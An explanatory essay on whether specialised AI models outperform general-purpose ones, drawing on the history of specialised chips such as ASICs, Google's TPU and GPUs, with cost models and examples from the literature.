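# Specialised versus general-purpose AI models, and the comparison with specialised hardware

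## What does it mean for a specialised model to beat a general one?

A general-purpose AI model is meant for many kinds of work, such as drafting letters, writing computer programs and answering questions about tax. Developers train a specialised model, sometimes starting from an existing model, to do a single task or serve a single field well. Developers and investors disagree about whether specialised models will last, and much of the debate draws on the history of computer chips. A computer's central processing unit (CPU) can run any program, but chips that do fewer things have taken over most of the heavy work in graphics and AI. These are mainly graphics processing units (GPUs), which carry out many simple calculations at once.

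Luis Ceze, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, gave a simple version of the argument from hardware in VentureBeat, a technology news site, in January 2024. A CPU has to handle tasks ranging from sorting data to controlling external devices, and that breadth takes circuitry, energy and time that a more specialised chip can use for calculation. Ceze saw the same trade-off in language models. OpenAI's GPT-4 could do surprising and complex things, but its generality required more parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model (trillions, according to a rumour Ceze repeated), so every answer took more computing and memory traffic. He argued that most AI tasks should be spread across many simpler models, with the large ones reserved for work that needs them. His first example was CodeLlama, Meta's model for writing programs, which he said offered good and possibly better accuracy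 at a much lower cost.

Others reply that general models keep improving, and that each new one can do more of what specialised models do. A specialised model therefore has to beat next year's general model as well as the one its developers tested it against.

Simian Words' *Why domain specific LLMs won't exist*, a personal blog post from the time of GPT-5.4, argues that what a model learns from mathematics or code carries over to other fields, so no limited set of data can produce the same ability. Its evidence is little more than a ChatGPT search that found no serious rival to the general models. *ELBench* (Jiang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence. It tested seven general-purpose models and two specialised for education, and reports that within months of the specialised models' release, general ones had matched or passed their education scores through ordinary version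 updates. The idea is older than either source. Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson" is the related claim that general methods which exploit growing computing power win in the long run. When PaLM was Google's main family of language models, The Next Platform reported Google's Jeff Dean describing a move away from separate models for separate tasks.

Ceze had a commercial stake in the matter, having led OctoML at the time. The company began by selling model optimisation, which makes a model run faster on given hardware. By 2023, as Ceze explained in a talk that year, it had added a service on which developers could run and fine-tune open models, so it stood to gain customers if developers used many small open models. It took the name OctoAI in the same month as the article, according to BigDATAwire's *People to Watch 2024* (2024), and Nvidia, the dominant maker of GPUs, bought it later that year,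 as GeekWire's *Chip giant Nvidia acquires OctoAI* reported.

None of that makes the argument wrong, and people still make it. Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026) restate it for the chip company Exstill in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*. They write that a frontier model has hundreds of billions or even trillions of parameters so that it can handle any request, while many of the jobs around it are narrow and repetitive, such as checking a message against a fixed list of safety labels. The comparison with chips is weak in one respect, because a model may get better at one task by training on another, whereas a processor gets no better at graphics by sorting lists.

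### Parameters, training and inference

Training sets a model's parameters, also called weights. For a language model, it consists largely of repeatedly predicting the next piece of text and adjusting the parameters after each error. Inference is running the finished model. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the computation for each token grows with the number of parameters in use.

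Manohararajah and Thangarasa give the count of multiplications for one token of a standard model:

N = P + 2 × (layers) × (attention heads per layer) × (numbers per head) × (tokens of context)

P is the number of parameters that the model uses for each token. The rest is attention, the step in which the model processes each token in relation to the text so far. The worked example is Qwen3-1.7B, a small model with 28 layers of 16 heads and 128 numbers per head. P is about 1.72 billion, and with some 16,000 tokens of context, attention adds 1.88 billion, for a total of 3.60 billion. The overhead that Ceze attributes to generality is in P, which makes up less than half of the total when a small model has a long text to read.

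P can also be much smaller than the model's total number of parameters. In a mixture of experts, a design now common among large models, each token passes through only some of the parameters. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters per token, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b uses 5.1 billion of its 117 billion, so both use less than 5%.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines general-purpose AI as models and systems "capable of performing a wide variety of tasks across different contexts", and adds that people frequently adapt them to particular fields. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given date. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and train further. Much of the specialised work starts from open-weight models such as Kimi K3 and gpt-oss-120b.

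### Ways to specialise a model

The deepest way to specialise a model is to design a new architecture, or arrangement of the calculations inside it, and train it on specialised data. The best-known example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. *When Domain-Specific Models Win*, an essay by the investment firm Variant, gives the reason for doing this: general models split their input into pieces suited to natural language, which may be a poor fit for molecules or formal proofs.

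A developer can also train a standard language-model architecture from scratch on one field's text, as was done with PubMedBERT for biomedicine and Galactica for science. *Large Language Models for History, Philosophy, and Sociology of Science* (2025), a survey of such methods, notes that this lets the developer choose the model's vocabulary, so that technical terms can be kept whole rather than split into fragments. However, *Towards EnergyGPT* (2025) puts the requirement at more than 100 billion tokens of text from the field, which is more than many fields can supply at a reasonable cost. Very narrow tasks may need far less. *Monotropic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes Mini-Enedina, a model trained on 60,000 synthetic examples of one kind of engineering analysis, how shafts bend under load. Its developers did not compare it with a general model fine-tuned on the same examples,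 so nobody knows whether training from scratch helped.

Fine-tuning starts from a model that already exists and trains it further. The developer can continue the next-word training on a field's documents (continued pretraining), train the model on worked examples of questions and good answers, or use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is adjusted according to its scores. Projects often combine these methods. Composer 2, a programming model from the software company Cursor, began as Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5; according to Variant, Cursor then continued its pretraining on code and added reinforcement learning on long programming tasks. General-purpose models are fine-tuned too. Bengio and colleagues report that a growing share of their progress comes from training after the initial stage, including training for specific tasks.

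Distillation uses the outputs of a larger model, the teacher, to train a smaller one, the student. The student can learn to match the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next token, which carry more information than a single right answer. It can also learn to imitate whole texts written by the teacher. In more recent methods, the student writes its own text, and training uses the teacher's probabilities to correct the student's mistakes. Exstill used distillation and further training for each task to turn one small architecture into four specialised models, including a safety checker and a model for financial questions.

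Retrieval and a harness don't change the model's parameters. With retrieval, software fetches relevant documents and gives them to the model along with the question. A harness is the software around the model that supplies tools, instructions and a sequence of steps. (Some tool use does involve training. Toolformer, for example, was fine-tuned on text containing calls to calculators and search engines.) *Survey of Specialized Large Language Model* (2025) counts retrieval and tool use as forms of specialisation, and a hospital that connects a general model to its own guidelines has built a specialised system. But the model inside it is still general-purpose. So if a frontier model with a good harness wins at some medical task, that is a success for general-purpose models, and the hospital can keep its guidelines and its harness when it replaces the model with a newer one.

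### Three senses of "outperform"

The claim that a specialised model outperforms a general one may mean that it gives the best answers at any price, better answers than a general model of the same size, or acceptable answers at the lowest cost. A model can meet one of these standards and fall far short of another. In a hypothetical case, an insurer wants to send 100,000 incoming emails a month to the right departments and will accept an error rate of up to 5%.

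| Model | Emails sent to the right department | Inference cost per month |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | 98% | $500 |
| Small general-purpose model | 88% | $20 |
| The same small model, fine-tuned on old emails | 96% | $20 |

If cost is ignored, the fine-tuned model loses to the frontier model, 96 to 98. It easily beats a general model of its own size. It is also the cheapest model that meets the insurer's standard, at a twenty-fifth of the frontier model's cost, excluding the one-time cost of fine-tuning. But its advantage over the frontier model depends on that standard. The fine-tuned model misdirects 2,000 more emails a month than the frontier model, and if each one takes 50 cents of a clerk's time to correct, the extra errors cost $1,000, more than the $480 saved by using the cheaper model. The break-even point is 24 cents an error.

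Real comparisons are often less clear about which sense they test. *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning about experiments from images and text, found an average accuracy of 37.3% for 24 general-purpose models and 25.0% for four science-specialised ones. These averages cover models of many sizes, so they don't exactly answer any of the three questions. Testing quality at any price would mean comparing the best model from each group, and testing quality at equal size would mean comparing pairs of models of the same size.

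*Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the general Llama-3.1-8B with UltraMedical, a medically fine-tuned model of the same family and size. UltraMedical did worse on both of the paper's tests of medical jargon and was more overconfident about medical terms. This result covers only one model and one narrow skill, but it shows that training on a field does not guarantee an advantage in that field, even at equal size. Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap*, got better results with German medicine. They adapted models of 7 billion parameters and compared their answers with those of Mistral-Small, a general model of 24 billion. Adaptation raised the smaller models' win rate about 3.5-fold. They call the result competitive, and it may well be, but the win rate must have started below about 29% to rise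 that much, and the smaller models may still lose more often than they win.

Composer 2 is the sort of case that defenders of specialised models have in mind when they compare cost at an accepted quality. Variant reports that it scored slightly above Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and slightly below GPT-5.4 on two programming benchmarks, one of them Cursor's own, and that its input price was a tenth of Opus 4.6's and a fifth of GPT-5.4's. These are prices to customers, which may not reflect what each company spends on inference.

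Efficiency has several measures, and one can improve while another gets worse. Manohararajah and Thangarasa ran Qwen3-1.7B on one Nvidia B300, a current data-centre GPU. With a single user, each token took 2.15 milliseconds and 994 millijoules of energy. When sixteen users shared the same model and chip, the energy per token fell to 347 millijoules, about a third, but each user waited 6.35 milliseconds per token, about three times as long. They therefore score a design on energy multiplied by delay, which hardly differs between the two settings. They also fix the quality of the answers before comparing designs, because otherwise a model could improve its score by giving worse answers faster.

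### Small and specialised are different properties

A model's size is the number of parameters it has, and its specialisation is what its developers trained it for. Specialised models are often small, and much of the writing on the subject doesn't distinguish the two properties. For example, of the four models Ceze names in a VentureBeat article, only CodeLlama is specialised. The other three, Llama-2-7B, Mistral and Zephyr, are small general-purpose models.

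*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper from researchers at Nvidia, defines a small model as one that fits on a common consumer device and runs there fast enough to serve one user. In 2025 that meant most models under 10 billion parameters. Several of the paper's examples, such as Microsoft's Phi and Hugging Face's SmolLM2, are general-purpose. Its main cost figure is that a model of 7 billion parameters is 10 to 30 times cheaper to serve than one of 70 to 175 billion. This saving depends on size alone, so a small general-purpose model would bring it too. Specialisation may recover, on one task, the quality lost by using a smaller model.

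The paper also describes the view it opposes, that a large model will always beat a small one of the same generation on any single language task, even if the small one was trained from scratch for that task. Someone who fully accepts this could still buy the small model, because the claim covers quality but not price.

Specialised models can be very large. Intern-S2 Preview, the best of the four science models on *Science Edge Evaluation*, has 397 billion parameters and scored 29.0%. InnoSpark-235B, one of the two education models that Jiang and colleagues tested, has 235 billion. Its developers made it by further training a large general model, which changes the parameters' values but not their number. Such a model costs about as much per token to run as the general model it came from, so it is worth using only if its answers are better.

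## Why do specialised chips beat general-purpose ones, and when are they worth building?

Specialising a chip can greatly reduce the energy each calculation takes, unlike specialising a model without changing its size. An application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC) may need a hundredth or even a five-hundredth of the energy a CPU uses for the same work. But designing one costs tens of millions of dollars upfront, and for decades CPUs improved so quickly that few applications could earn that money back.

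### Where a CPU's energy goes

A CPU runs a program as a long sequence of simple instructions, such as "add these two numbers". It has to fetch each instruction from memory, decode it, read the numbers from a small internal store, do the arithmetic and put the result back, though the user only needs the arithmetic. Dally, Turakhia and Han estimate in *Domain-Specific Hardware Accelerators* that fetching and interpreting an instruction takes 10 to 4,000 times as much energy as a simple operation like an addition.

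Hameed, Qadeer and colleagues (2011), in *Understanding Sources of Inefficiency in General-Purpose Chips*, measured this energy in one real task, encoding high-definition video in the H.264 format. They chose it partly because companies already sold ASICs for it that they could compare against. An Intel Pentium 4 used about 2,023 millijoules per frame and encoded 11 frames a second. An ASIC used 4 millijoules per frame and encoded 30 frames a second, with a fifteenth of the chip area. The Intel figures are scaled up from lower-resolution video. If anything, they understate the gap, because the Pentium's software took shortcuts that made the compression about 20% less efficient.

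They then took a general-purpose chip with four small processors, which also used about 500 times the ASIC's energy, and changed its design in steps to see what would close the gap. Each instruction on the original design used about 140 picojoules (a picojoule is a trillionth of a joule). Video encoding mostly adds and subtracts small whole numbers, 8 to 16 bits long, and each operation needs only a few tenths of a picojoule. If it needs 0.3, the whole instruction uses over 450 times as much energy as the arithmetic inside it, which is nearly all of the gap between the two chips.

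The processor's inefficiency is spread across its parts. Removing all the energy used to fetch instructions would have improved efficiency by less than a third. In slides from an earlier conference talk, Hameed, Qadeer and colleagues (2010) calculated that even removing everything except the arithmetic units would give only a 20-fold improvement. Those units handle larger and more varied numbers than video needs, and used around 5 picojoules for an operation that could take less than one.

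One remedy, which ordinary CPUs already use, is to make each instruction do more. A parallel instruction applies the same operation to many numbers at once, so the chip fetches and decodes only one instruction for all of them. Hameed and colleagues added instructions that worked on up to 18 numbers together, let the processors start two or three instructions at the same moment, and merged some common pairs of operations into one. These changes cut energy use by a factor of about 10, but the chip still used 50 times as much energy as the ASIC. About 90% of its energy was still overhead, because each operation uses so little energy that even ten or twenty of them use less than the overhead of one instruction.

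Further gains required custom units for the particular algorithms in H.264. For example, an encoder saves space by describing a block of the picture as a shifted copy of part of the previous frame, and it finds the best match by trying many positions. At each position it compares 256 pairs of pixels and adds up the differences. Neighbouring positions use nearly all the same pixels, but a processor with ordinary parallel instructions keeps reloading and rearranging them. The custom unit stored the pixels next to 256 small subtracting circuits and could shift all the pixels by one position in a single step. One instruction did hundreds of operations, and the chip never had to store the intermediate results.

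With two or three such units for each part of the encoder, the chip matched the ASIC's speed and used at most three times as much energy. Over a third of the chip's energy now went on arithmetic. The chip could still run other programs, but the new units were useful for little besides video.

The final stage of encoding, packing the results into a stream of bits, was harder to improve because each step depends on the one before. Parallel instructions made it only 1.1 times as fast. Custom units made it 17 times as fast and cut its energy use by a factor of 8, much smaller gains than in the other stages. This stage used under 2% of the energy at the start, but more than any other stage once the others became efficient.

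A factor of five hundred is probably near the top of the range for this kind of saving. Hameed and colleagues note that operations on floating-point numbers, which can represent fractions and very large values, use about ten times as much energy as the small sums in video. A processor that does ten floating-point operations per instruction is therefore already close to the best possible efficiency. If a program spends most of its energy moving data to and from memory, an ASIC will use about as much energy as a processor. In lecture slides from Stanford (2025), an ASIC for the Fourier transform, a standard calculation in signal processing, matched the speed of one CPU core with about a hundredth of the power and a thousandth of the chip area.

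GPU designers have used the same methods. Nvidia's 2023 conference keynote, *Hardware for Deep Learning*, breaks down a thousandfold increase over ten years in how fast a single Nvidia GPU could run AI models. Shorter number formats contributed a factor of about 16, instructions that each did more arithmetic about 12.5, and skipping zeros another 2. Better manufacturing, which had driven most of the progress in CPUs, contributed only about 2.5.

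### Work that suits a specialised chip

A GPU is less specialised than an ASIC, but comparing it with a CPU still shows what a designer gives up by specialising. *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (Thompson and Spanuth, 2018) lists the specifications of a typical CPU and a typical GPU of the time.

| | CPU (Intel Xeon E5-2690v4) | GPU (Nvidia P100) |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations in parallel | 28 | 3,584 |
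| Clock speed | 2.6–3.5 GHz | 1.1 GHz |
| Memory bandwidth | 76.8 GB per second | 732 GB per second |
| Delay in reaching the nearest memory | 5–12 clock cycles | 80 clock cycles |

The GPU does 128 times as many calculations in each clock cycle but has less than half as many cycles a second, so on these figures it does roughly 40 to 50 times as many calculations a second. It can also move nearly ten times as much data. However, it waits at least 16 times as long for any particular piece of data, after accounting for its slower clock. Requesting data well in advance avoids most of the harm from this wait, but the chip can't do that when the result of one calculation determines which data the next one needs.

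These specifications exaggerate the GPU's practical advantage, because a single CPU thread can also use parallel instructions. Nvidia itself measured speed-ups from 5-fold for a plasma physics program to more than 35-fold for an image-recognition neural network, figures that Thompson and Spanuth reproduce. Researchers at Intel objected that such comparisons use poorly optimised CPU software. With better software, they found the GPU was still faster, but by a factor of 2.5.

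Thompson and Spanuth, drawing on the computer architects John Hennessy and David Patterson, list four properties that make a calculation suitable for a specialised chip. The work should split into many independent parts (parallelism). It should repeat the same steps in a predictable order (regularity), so that the designer can lay out a fixed path for the data. It should involve a lot of calculation for each memory access (locality). And it should tolerate low precision, because short numbers need smaller circuits. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) reports that multiplying 8-bit whole numbers can take a sixth of the energy and area of multiplying 16-bit floating-point numbers. For addition, the saving is 13-fold in energy and 38-fold in area.

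Databases that handle payments are a counterexample. Many companies would buy a chip that made them faster, but an expert whom Thompson and Spanuth interviewed said that no such chip was in wide use. Customers make transactions at unpredictable times, and running them in parallel can cause errors. Suppose two requests arrive to withdraw $100 each from an account that holds $125. If the computer checks both requests at once, it approves both, and the bank pays out $200.

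A chip also needs software. IBM, Sony and Toshiba developed a specialised processor called Cell, whose first major use was in the PlayStation 3 games console in 2006. They discontinued it three years later, partly because it was hard to program, according to Thompson and Spanuth. Nearly every computer already contained a GPU for graphics, but few programmers used GPUs for anything else until special programming languages made it easier. Dally and colleagues likewise say that most applications need changes before an accelerator can speed them up much.

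### Google's first TPU

Neural networks have all four properties to a large degree, since running one mostly means multiplying large grids of numbers. The best-documented early case of a company building a chip for them is Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), an ASIC. Google had discussed special hardware since 2006 but decided against it, because its few suitable applications could run on spare capacity in its data centres for almost nothing. In 2013 it projected that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, the neural networks for recognising speech would double its need for computing. It designed, built and installed the TPU in 15 months, aiming for ten times the performance of GPUs for the same money.

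The main part of the TPU is a grid of 256 by 256 units, each of which multiplies two 8-bit numbers and adds the result to a running total. Numbers pass directly from each unit to its neighbour, which saves the energy of reading them from memory again for every operation. Control circuits take up 2% of the chip. The TPU has no caches and, unlike a CPU, doesn't try to save time by guessing which instruction will come next.

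Leaving out those features also made response times more consistent, because the features make a CPU faster on average but make the time for individual requests vary. The developers of one Google application required 99% of responses to arrive within 7 milliseconds. To meet that limit, the CPU and GPU had to process requests in small groups and ran at 42% and 37% of their maximum speed, while the TPU ran at 80%.

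Jouppi and colleagues measured six applications that together made up 95% of the TPU's work at Google. They compared one TPU with an Intel Haswell CPU and with one of the two processors on an Nvidia K80 GPU card.

| Application | GPU speed (CPU = 1) | TPU speed (CPU = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Simple network A | 2.5 | 41.0 |
| Simple network B | 0.3 | 18.5 |
| Sequence network A | 0.4 | 3.5 |
| Sequence network B | 1.2 | 1.2 |
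| Image-type network A | 1.6 | 40.3 |
| Image-type network B | 2.7 | 71.0 |
| Average, weighted by use | 1.9 | 29.2 |

The simple networks connect every unit in one layer to every unit in the next, the sequence networks process items such as words in order, and the image-type networks look for local patterns. One of the image-type networks may be part of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, which treated the board much like a picture.

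The TPU's speed advantage varied widely around this average, partly because a specialised chip can only work as fast as data reaches it. On the second sequence network, the TPU was no faster than the GPU and barely faster than the CPU, because it spent 62% of its cycles waiting for the network's weights to load from memory. To keep its grid busy, the TPU has to do about 1,350 operations per byte of weights it fetches, but this network required only 96. Memory speed limited four of the six applications in this way. Jouppi and colleagues estimated that giving the TPU the K80's faster memory would roughly triple its average speed, whereas raising its clock speed would do almost nothing.

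The TPU's measured energy advantage depends on whether the comparison includes the ordinary CPU that each TPU server also needs. With that CPU included, the TPU server did 17 to 34 times as much work per watt as the CPU server and 14 to 16 times as much as the GPU server. With it excluded, the advantage rose to 41 to 83 times over the CPU and 25 to 29 times over the GPU. The commonly quoted range of 30 to 80 times comes from these larger numbers.

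Part of that advantage came from the software, because Google's CPUs ran the networks with floating-point numbers when they too could have used 8-bit ones. A later article by the TPU's developers, *A Domain-Specific Architecture for Deep Neural Networks*, reports that one network ran about 3.5 times as fast on the CPU with 8-bit arithmetic. If the other networks gained as much, the TPU's lead over the CPU would shrink from 41–83 times to 12–24.

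Nvidia also objected that the K80 was not its latest GPU. Google replied that a newer GPU should be compared with a newer TPU, and that the newer Nvidia chips lacked the error checking Google's data centres required. Nvidia's objections affect the size of the TPU's lead, but I would be surprised if they eliminated a lead this large.

The TPU also has to be busy for the saving to be worth much. At 10% of its full workload it still used 88% of its full power, against 56% for the CPU. Its designers had left out many energy-saving features to meet the 15-month schedule.

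### How many chips are enough?

A specialised chip may perform better than a general one and still be a bad investment. Thompson and Spanuth put the fixed cost of designing a specialised chip and preparing it for manufacture at about $80 million with the newest manufacturing process in 2018, and about $30 million with an older one. Makers of general chips also face large fixed costs, but can spread them over hundreds of millions of buyers. A buyer of specialised chips could also have spent the money on a series of general chips, each better than the last.

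Let P_u be the speed of a general chip today and P_s the speed of the specialised one. General chips improve by a fraction λ every year, so at a constant price their speed after t years is P_u × (1 + λ)^t. The specialised chip keeps the same speed. Now let T be the number of years for which the price of one specialised chip would keep the buyer supplied with general ones. Over those T years, the specialised chip does this much work:

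P_s × T

The work done by the general chips is the area under their rising curve. Thompson and Spanuth simplify by treating the buyer as upgrading continuously, so the area is the integral of P_u × (1 + λ)^t from 0 to T:

P_u × ((1 + λ)^T − 1) / ln(1 + λ)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Both options cost the same, so the specialised chip is the better buy if it does at least as much work. Dividing both amounts by P_u × T gives the rule:

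P_s / P_u ≥ ((1 + λ)^T − 1) / (T × ln(1 + λ))

The left side is the speed-up from specialising, and the right side is the general chips' average speed over the period, as a multiple of their speed today.

T depends on prices. If a buyer keeps each general chip for m years, T is m multiplied by the price of a specialised chip and divided by the price of a general one. Thompson and Spanuth assume that both kinds cost the same amount κ to manufacture and that sellers add the same percentage of profit. From Intel's accounts, they estimate that the fixed costs of a general chip add about as much again, so it costs 2κ in total. A specialised chip costs κ plus its share of the fixed cost F, which is F/N if the maker produces N of them. Therefore:

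T = m × (κ + F/N) / 2κ = (m/2) × (1 + F/(κN))

They set m at 4 years, F at $30 million and κ at $50, which is roughly what Intel spent on making each processor in 2015. Suppose a company wants 83,000 specialised chips. Each one costs $411, made up of $361 of the fixed cost and $50 for manufacturing, while a general chip costs $100. The same money would buy 4.11 general chips, each used for four years, so T is about 16.5 years. In the early 2000s general chips improved by 48% a year. At that rate they would be about 634 times as fast after 16.5 years, and the right side of the rule comes to 633 / (16.5 × 0.392), or about 98. So the specialised chip would have to be roughly 100 times as fast as today's general chip to be worth buying.

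The table gives the number of chips needed at this rate and at 8% a year, the rate for 2008 to 2013.

| Speed-up from specialising | Chips needed if general chips improve 48% a year | Chips needed if they improve 8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100-fold | 83,000 | 15,000 |
| 10-fold | 167,000 | 27,000 |
| 2-fold | 1,000,000 | 81,000 |

When general-purpose chips were improving by 48% a year, an application that needed around 83,000 chips had to gain a 100-fold speed-up to justify a specialised chip, but a 2-fold speed-up was enough once improvement slowed to 8%. The slowdown helped applications with small speed-ups most. The number of chips needed to justify specialising fell by a factor of 12 for a 2-fold speed-up and by a factor of less than 6 for a 100-fold speed-up.

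This follows from the rule, whose right side depends only on T multiplied by ln(1 + λ). The logarithm is about a fifth as large when λ is 8% as when it is 48%, so for any given speed-up, T can be about five times as long. A specialised chip can therefore cost about five times as much and still be worth buying, which lets the maker recover the fixed cost from fewer customers. A similar rate of improvement will matter for the choice between AI models.

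I wouldn't take the exact numbers of chips too seriously. No company plans to run a chip for 16 years, and for a 100-fold speed-up at the lower rate, T is more than 80 years. The rule is best understood as a way of comparing costs. It also values work done in the last year as much as work done today, which favours general chips because they do most of their work late in the period. In the example of 83,000 chips, a company that needs a lot of computing now could pay about four times as much per chip for 100 times the speed, and would probably do so at once. On the other hand, the rule assumes that the specialised chip stays useful for the whole period, which is unlikely if the calculations change.

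The cost of rewriting software can matter more than any of this. Thompson and Spanuth estimate it at $11 a line. Rewriting a program of 100,000 lines adds about $1 million to the fixed cost, which makes little difference, but rewriting Microsoft Office, with about 45 million lines, would add around $500 million. For a given speed-up and rate of improvement, the number of chips needed to justify a specialised design rises in proportion to the fixed cost. With a 2-fold speed-up at the 8% rate, Office would therefore need about 1.4 million chips instead of 81,000. A company that has rewritten its software for a specialised chip would also have to pay again to go back.

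### What happened when general chips slowed down

For about thirty years, manufacturers could make transistors smaller and faster without using more power per unit of chip area. This stopped in about 2004 or 2005, when current leaking through tiny transistors became a serious problem. On a standard test of CPU speed, yearly improvement fell from 52% to 22%. Thompson and Spanuth base their rule instead on the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' estimate of performance for the money, which rose by 48% a year in 2000–2004, 29% in 2004–2008 and 8% in 2008–2013. A buyer who waits ten years gets about 50 times as much performance for the same money at 48% a year, but only about twice as much at 8%.

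Specialised chips spread around when the rule predicts. Until 2010, only a handful of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers used them. After that, the share of new entries to the list that used them rose by about 3 percentage points a year, and 2018 was the first year in which specialised processors added more performance to the list than general-purpose ones. By then, general-purpose processors took up less than 20% of the area of an iPhone's main chip.

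Specialisation had causes other than the slowdown in CPU improvement. Neural networks became much more useful after 2012, which created huge demand for the kind of calculation that GPUs do well. Google would probably have wanted a TPU even if CPUs had kept improving at the old rate. Thompson and Spanuth count neural network users among those who would have specialised anyway. Phone makers also wanted specialised chips to save battery power.

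They also attribute the long dominance of general chips to a virtuous cycle, in which sales of early processors paid for better ones, which attracted more buyers, whose money paid for the next improvement. The cycle began in 1969, when the Japanese company Busicom asked Intel for a calculator chip. Intel built a general processor and programmed it to work as a calculator, so that it could sell the same chip for other uses. By 2018 the world had more than 2 billion personal computers, and Intel had spent $183 billion in a decade on research and factories.

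Being useful for many things isn't enough to start such a cycle. In the 1910s Hamilton Beach sold a general-purpose electric motor for the home, which could power a sewing machine or several other appliances. It cost $11.50, while a sewing machine with its own motor cost $35. If motors had improved as quickly as computer chips later did, one cheap standard motor might have become good enough for everything from a fan to a blender. But powerful motors stayed expensive, so manufacturers put a different motor in each appliance.

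Thompson and Spanuth think the cycle for processors has reversed and become what they call a fragmenting cycle. When general-purpose chips improve slowly, people replace their computers less often and some buyers move to specialised chips. That leaves less money for improving general-purpose chips, so they improve even more slowly and more buyers leave. According to Intel's chief executive, by 2016 people were replacing their computers every five or six years instead of every four. The cost of building factories and developing new manufacturing processes had also been rising by 13% a year, while the chip market grew by 5%. The number of companies making the most advanced chips fell from 25 in 2002–2003 to four in 2014–2016, and one of those four then announced that it would not develop the next generation.

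Some users lose out in such a world, including database owners and climate scientists. Climate models might run well on a specialised chip, but there are too few climate scientists to pay for one. Thousands of small users might together need enough chips to justify developing one, yet fail to organise a joint purchase. Cloud companies can solve part of this problem by paying for a chip themselves and renting it out, as Google was already doing with the TPU by 2018.

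Slower progress in general chips clearly makes specialised ones more attractive. I am less convinced by the other half of the fragmenting cycle, which says that buyers who switch to specialised chips cause much of the slowdown. Thompson and Spanuth themselves say that physical limits were perhaps the most important outside cause of the slowdown. Their argument also relies on specialised chips using older manufacturing processes, as many did at the time. A specialised chip that uses the newest process helps to pay for that process, which general chips can then use too.

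## Has specialised hardware stayed specialised?

Many specialised chips no longer exist as separate products, because CPU makers built the same circuits into the CPU. The most successful specialised chip, the GPU, became flexible enough that most of its work in data centres is now unrelated to graphics. A smaller group, including Bitcoin-mining chips, has remained about as specialised as it was at the start.

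### Circuits that moved into the CPU

In 1980 Intel introduced the 8087, a separate chip that did floating-point arithmetic for its CPUs. Without one, a personal computer had to use many whole-number instructions for each floating-point operation, which was much slower. In 1989 Intel built a floating-point unit into the 486 CPU, and the market for separate floating-point chips soon disappeared.

Other specialised functions also moved into general-purpose processors. In 1997 Intel added parallel instructions to its PC processors, a technique Cray's supercomputers had used since the 1970s. Intel added instructions for AES, the standard encryption method, in 2010, and moved basic graphics onto its main CPU chips in 2011.

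A specialised circuit is still specialised after it is built into a CPU. The 486's floating-point unit did only floating-point arithmetic, but buyers no longer paid for it separately. Building in a circuit made sense when shrinking transistors left room for it on the chip and enough buyers would use it. High-end graphics has mostly stayed on a separate chip because a large GPU needs more area, power and memory bandwidth than the CPU beside it.

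Specialised machines could also lose to general-purpose ones without being absorbed into them. Thompson and Spanuth note that many early supercomputers used specialised hardware, but spending millions of dollars to develop it stopped being worthwhile once ordinary processors were improving exponentially.

### How the GPU became general

Graphics chips of the 1990s carried out a fixed series of steps, such as filling triangles with colour and texture. Game developers wanted effects that the chips' designers hadn't planned for, so from 2001 Nvidia's GPUs could run shaders, short programs that calculate the position of a triangle's corner or the colour of a pixel. Researchers found that they could use shaders for other calculations by expressing those calculations as graphics, for example by storing two grids of numbers as images and having the GPU "draw" their product.

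In 2006 Nvidia replaced the separate units for processing vertices and pixels in its GPUs with one kind of processor that could handle both. The next year it released CUDA, which let people program the GPU in a version of C without writing graphics code.

Neural networks turned out to suit this hardware very well. Thompson and Spanuth report that before deep learning moved to specialised processors, it couldn't compete with other methods of image recognition, which themselves made about five times as many errors as people. They also report that by 2019, nine of the ten most power-efficient supercomputers used Nvidia GPUs.

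The GPU is only partly general-purpose, and it still needs a CPU to run the operating system. Nvidia has also made it more specialised again. Since 2017, Nvidia's data-centre GPUs have contained tensor cores, which do little except multiply small grids of numbers.

### The wheel of reincarnation

T. H. Myer and Ivan Sutherland described a similar process in a 1968 paper on the design of display processors. On early displays the CPU had to plot every point, and the screen went black whenever the CPU did anything else. Engineers built hardware that read a list of points from memory and kept redrawing them. They then let it reuse part of a list, so that the letter A had to be stored only once. Next they added arithmetic for drawing lines and a test for when to stop repeating a step. By then the display hardware was a computer running its own programs, and the obvious next step was to add simpler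 hardware to keep the picture on the screen.

Myer and Sutherland called this the wheel of reincarnation. The *wheel of reincarnation* entry in the Jargon File, a long-running glossary of programmers' slang, adds a step in which someone decides that having two unequal processors is inefficient and moves the function back into the CPU. The entry lists several turns of the wheel in graphics and at least one or two in communications and floating-point processors.

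Floating-point arithmetic fits the full version, since it left the CPU and came back. GPUs fit the original version better. They grew from fixed functions into programmable computers and then gained specialised units of their own, called tensor cores, but only basic GPUs have returned to the CPU. In an email exchange in Ruizendaal (2023), *Origins of the frame buffer device*, the programmer Rob Pike complained that the wheel's bearings had "rusted solid" for about a decade. Paul Ruizendaal replied that the history of GPUs shows it turning decade after decade. Pike and Ruizendaal may have been thinking of different halves of the cycle.

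### Makimoto's wave

In 1987, Tsugio Makimoto, an engineer at Hitachi, proposed another cycle, in which the chip industry switched between standard and custom products every ten years. *Implications of Makimoto's Wave* (Makimoto, 2013) extended the pattern to 2027.

| Period | Direction | Main example |
|---|---|---|
| 1957–1967 | Standard | Interchangeable transistors |
| 1967–1977 | Custom | Chips for calculators and watches |
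| 1977–1987 | Standard | Microprocessors |
| 1987–1997 | Custom | ASICs |
| 1997–2007 | Standard | Chips that customers program after manufacture |
| 2007–2017 | Custom | Phone and tablet chips |
| 2017–2027 (forecast) | Standard | Flexible chips that combine several kinds of processor |

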